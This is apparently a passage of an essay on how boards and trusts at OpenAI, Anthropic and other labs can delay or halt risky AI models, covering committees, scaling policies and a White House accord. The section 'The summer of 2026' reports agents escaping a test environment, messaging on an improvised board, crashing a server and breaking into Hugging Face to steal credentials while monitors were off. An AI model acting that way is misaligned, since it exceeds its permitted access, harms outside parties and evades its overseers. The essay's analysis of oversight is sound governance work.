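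Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the OpenAI Foundation's board but may attend every meeting of the company's board. He receives all the information the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they are given about AI safety.

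The memorandum also requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This rule directly addresses the problem that limited liability creates, because a director who sees a 1% chance of disaster has no duty to weigh it against a billion dollars of profit. But the mission does not set a maximum risk, and a director could sincerely believe that humanity benefits if OpenAI releases a model before a less careful rival does.

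Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Some evidence supports this. Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more information had also delayed other models, and that managers had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the restructuring, calls this encouraging but says nobody outside the company knows when the delays happened or why.

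The lack of resistance may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they did not much mind. Normally, an internal staff group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee's power matters most when it disagrees with that decision, and there is no public record of the committee overruling a chief executive who wanted to release a model.

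The Foundation's independence is also incomplete, because nearly all of its directors sit on the company's board (Fortune, 2026). Fried, a critic quoted in the article, argues that today's directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He does not expect them to do anything reckless soon, but thinks people should judge a structure by how it would work over decades with different directors.

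*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, would not serve on the company's board. OpenAI met this condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led alignment work at the company, to the Foundation's board. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

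The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any staff of their own. They could probably get some, because the company must provide the resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Without such staff, Kolter may know only what managers chose to put in the directors' papers, even though he can read everything the company's directors read.

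### The summer of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain has assembled the sequence of events, mostly from what OpenAI and its researchers disclosed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | AI agents that should have been isolated begin exchanging messages on an improvised message board |
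| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advise that they do not need to stop it |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face |

About 700 agents took part in the attack, running code on Hugging Face's servers and stealing internal credentials. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The monitors that OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. The New York Times later reported that executives had ignored staff's security concerns months before the attack (cited in Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

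Nobody has said publicly whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about any of this before the attack. Its best-known power is to halt a release, but these models did their damage during testing. The committee also oversees development, so it could have required staff to stop any evaluation in which a model reached the internet without permission, and to get Kolter's agreement before restarting it. That rule would have prevented OpenAI from resuming on 7 July without consulting him, but only if staff had recognised what was happening. They might not have, because a team noticed the agents' messages as early as May and did not understand how serious they were.

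At about the same time, an OpenAI model reached one of the company's own capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for stopping development of a model that reaches a "critical" level in certain dangerous abilities. It left the safeguards for such models to be written later, but before any model reached that level. When a new model, Astra, approached that level in hacking, OpenAI paused some of its training and testing. On 18 August it announced that it would slow training, adopt new safeguards and update the framework. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. Not For Private Gain found that by September OpenAI had classified Astra as critical but had not updated the framework. OpenAI has since released the model.

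OpenAI did not redefine hacking ability to bring Astra below the threshold, and in that respect it behaved better than the banks that changed their risk models while over a limit. It also paused, which was presumably expensive. But the company was deciding what the threshold required after it had built the model and while preparing to sell it. A board that wants a threshold to hold should approve the safeguards before anyone knows which product they will delay.

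OpenAI has also published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework leaves out the commitment to stop development at critical levels and mostly covers models that outsiders can use. California can fine the company under SB 53 for breaking this framework. A board might reasonably keep a strict internal policy and a looser legal one, so that it can experiment with ambitious rules without being sued over them. But the state can then enforce only the looser rules, leaving the stricter ones to the board.

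### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026 with a different structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describes the trustees as experts in AI and ethics who would gain the power to elect most of the board over time.

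According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of the seven. The seven founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. If the founders agree, they win any ordinary shareholder vote, even if every other investor opposes them. The trust's four directors can outvote the other three, but only if all four attend and agree.

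That majority has been fragile in practice. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's seats was vacant in early October 2026, before the flotation. This left three directors the trust had chosen and three it had not. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken a tie, including one over whether to delay a model, even though the board was supposed to oversee him.

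The trust does not decide on releases. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes the process in the prospectus. A specialist team tests each model for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company then decides case by case whether to release it, restrict it or hold it back. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee this process. Under the separate Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether the risk assessments and resulting plans are adequate.

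Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on releases. The directors could presumably still order managers to wait, since company law gives a board authority over the business. If managers refused, the board could dismiss the chief executive, and if the directors would not act, the trust could replace the four directors it appoints. These measures are powerful but slow and disruptive for a dispute about one month's delay, and dismissing the chief executive went badly for OpenAI's directors.

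Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision, whereas Anthropic's could do it by voting with the founders. This power makes sense as protection against trustees who lose touch with the company or behave badly. But employees own shares, so if the trust's directors delayed a valuable model, many of the people who could overrule them would be losing money from the delay.

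Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The directors it had chosen by October were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, a drug company that has to prove its products are safe before selling them. All three have experience of large organisations, but none is known for technical work on AI, so they would need help to challenge the company's evaluations.

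Outside shareholders can do little to defend the trust. Sharma reports that an investor or group can enforce the trust agreement in court only if it has held at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year and keeps that holding until the case ends. At a valuation of about $2 trillion, such a stake could easily be worth more than $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but a pension fund worried about safety would have to persuade someone else to act.

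### What Anthropic's revised policy gave up

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, came close to being a board-approved limit on severe risk. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. Managers could propose changes to the policy, but the board had to approve them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

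Anthropic's board approved a major change on 24 February 2026. According to Parallax, an anonymous blog, the earlier version had an unconditional requirement to stop, while the new version requires stopping only if Anthropic is leading the race and there is a material risk of catastrophe. The blog says the company gave three reasons: uncertainty about whether models had reached the thresholds was confusing the public case for safety, political hostility to regulation made the commitment an easy target, and the strictest requirements needed coordination across the industry. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors pressed ahead would not have helped anyone.

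This is the reasoning of the race models in economics, and it may well be correct. But the new condition has a flaw that the old one lacked. If two developers had equally dangerous models and each believed the other was slightly ahead, neither would have to stop under the revised policy. Both could honestly believe this, since it is often hard to tell which company is leading.

Parallax also reports another reason, from Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the revision at Anthropic. He said the strict commitment had put pressure on teams to play down their assessments of what models could do, because a high assessment might force the company to stop. Banks had the same trouble with limits that were about to restrict a profitable business. This is a serious objection to strict limits, since a board with a strict limit and distorted measurements may be worse off than one with a softer limit and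 accurate ones. But a board could keep the strict limit and have the models measured by outsiders, or by staff whose pay does not depend on the release.

Critics doubt that the policy still binds the company. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (2026) considers five possible checks on Anthropic's next training run and argues that only the trust might work. The other four, including the scaling policy and Anthropic's customers, no longer work or never did, it argues. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read an early draft of the revised policy. He told *Time* that he understood the change but worried that, with no clear thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

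The policy does require both the board and the trust to explicitly approve the risk report if Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because its model adds relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. That argument could let every developer's standards slip a little at a time. Requiring approval from trustees who own no shares gives the company a reason to make the argument carefully. Sharma asks who would make sure that managers sought the approval before going ahead.

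Anthropic changed its policy openly, gave its reasons and broke no rules, much as a payment company might raise its tolerance for outages from four hours to six. But the revision shows that a board-approved limit can last only as long as the board wants it to. The trust's directors were not yet a majority when the board approved the revision. According to Parallax, they became one seven weeks later, on 14 April, when Narasimhan joined. An earlier majority might not have changed the decision, since the trust's directors may have agreed with the founders that the revision was needed.

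### The White House accord

Several large American developers have since promised to involve their boards. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Musk for xAI (now part of his rocket company, SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

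The text, most of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), has four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
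- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This is roughly the three lines model with outside auditors added as a fourth layer. That layer is valuable because the directors would hear from the auditors directly, so a chief executive could not easily keep a bad report from the board. Zuckerberg said the directors would review the auditors' reports independently, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

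But the accord, as reported, sets no risk tolerance, meaning a maximum probability or amount of harm, and does not ask companies to set one. The auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended" (quoted from the accord in the Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, 2026), and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. If a developer designs a filter to stop 90% of requests for help with biological weapons, and the filter stops 90%, the auditor could truthfully report that it is operating as intended even though one request in ten gets through. The committee has to make sure that problems are fixed, but nothing in the reported text gives it the power to stop a release until they are.

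The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The companies accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

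It had no deadlines until December, when the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Assign staff to watch over the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls, and aim to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is complying |

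The companies have firm dates for hiring people but only a target date for the directors' meeting. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before that meeting, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The first committees may therefore meet with little to read except their managers' plans. They could still use the meeting to tell the auditors what to investigate and ask managers which test result would make them cancel a release.

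### Directors whom a founder can replace

At Google, Meta and SpaceX, the members of an independent committee would come from a board that one or two people can largely choose. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, have just over half of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Zuckerberg has about 60% of Meta's, and Musk has most of SpaceX's. A director who is formally independent of the managers could block a model and then lose the next election because one shareholder objects, and at Meta and SpaceX that shareholder is also the chief executive.

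Anthropic's founders have borrowed from this tradition. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares their special share with the structure of the New York Times, where family control is meant to protect the newspaper's journalism from investors who want quick profits. A founder who takes severe risks seriously could similarly protect safety by ignoring shareholders who complain about a delay. For example, Page and Brin could tell Google to hold back a model for a year, and no investor could remove them for it.

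When a founder controls the company, any limit depends on what the founder wants. A founder who favours speed can remove directors who disagree, while one who favours caution has little need of a board to enforce it. In either case, the board can offer information and argument but can do little to limit the founder. Anthropic's trust is an improvement on the arrangements at the other three companies because the founders do not choose most of the directors.

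Regulators can give directors some protection even at a founder-controlled company. When the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook in 2019, it also required an independent privacy committee of the board. A separate committee of independent directors had to nominate its members, and only a supermajority could remove them, so Zuckerberg could not dismiss them on his own. The White House accord has no such rule for the new safety committees, though a company could adopt one.

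| Company | Independent information | Power to stop a release | Protection for directors who use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The committee's chair attends company board meetings, but has no known staff of his own | Explicit, even for models within the company's thresholds | The Foundation appoints the company's directors, but most of its own directors sit on both boards |
| Anthropic | A safety and risk committee | General authority over managers, and a veto when the company argues that its model adds little risk | The trust chooses four of seven directors, but founders and employees together can overrule it |
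| Google, Meta and SpaceX | Auditors' reports, once the accord takes effect | General authority over managers | Little, since founders control most of the votes |

Only OpenAI has explicitly given a body of directors the power to halt a model for safety reasons. That body's greatest weakness is probably a lack of information, since the events of summer 2026 suggest that even OpenAI's managers did not know what their models were doing.

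### Would a refusal hold today?

There are good reasons to think a board would do better now than in 2023. Kolter's committee has obtained delays without a revolt. California's attorney general can sue OpenAI over its promises and must receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's powers. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, which still opposes the restructuring, called the final terms a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal.

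Some executives also say they want to go more slowly. Basu reports that Altman delayed OpenAI's flotation until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Amodei has argued for slowing development across the industry. A board whose chief executive already wants to wait may only have to support the decision. Staff might also back a board that stopped a model for a clear reason, particularly after seeing their own company's agents break into another business.

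A short pause looks affordable too. Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chiefs to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Mowshowitz's figures allow a rough estimate for Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $131 billion on hand. If a 90-day delay cost it a fifth of one quarter's revenue, it would lose about $3.4 billion, or less than 3% of its cash. A director told that the company could not survive such a delay would have reason to ask for the calculation.

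Anthropic's directors can refuse one release, but they would find it very hard to refuse several in a row, which a strict tolerance might require if safeguards stopped improving. The company has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, about six times the money it has, and can pay for that only if revenue keeps growing quickly. Its prospectus describes using AI to build better AI as central to its plans. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so, and he concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

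Employees also have more money at stake now. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, about 16 times the valuation in the share sale that Altman's dismissal put at risk. Staff who own shares may care about safety and still find reasons to doubt a test result that would cost them a lot of money. According to Duball, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies can reduce the risks. That may be too pessimistic about boards, but he is right that no board can remove competitive pressure by itself.

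Companies could do more to protect their directors before a dispute begins. A board could publish the conditions under which it would stop a model, so that staff know them before joining and investors before buying shares. It could guarantee that directors who order a pause keep their seats until an outside review is finished, and require anyone who overrides the pause to sign a written explanation first. OpenAI's board could not easily have arranged these measures over a weekend in 2023, after its dispute had begun.

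OpenAI could also make its record much more informative by publishing which models the committee had delayed, for how long, and whether managers had wanted to release them. Outsiders could then judge whether the directors had enforced a limit or had merely asked for more time when nobody objected.
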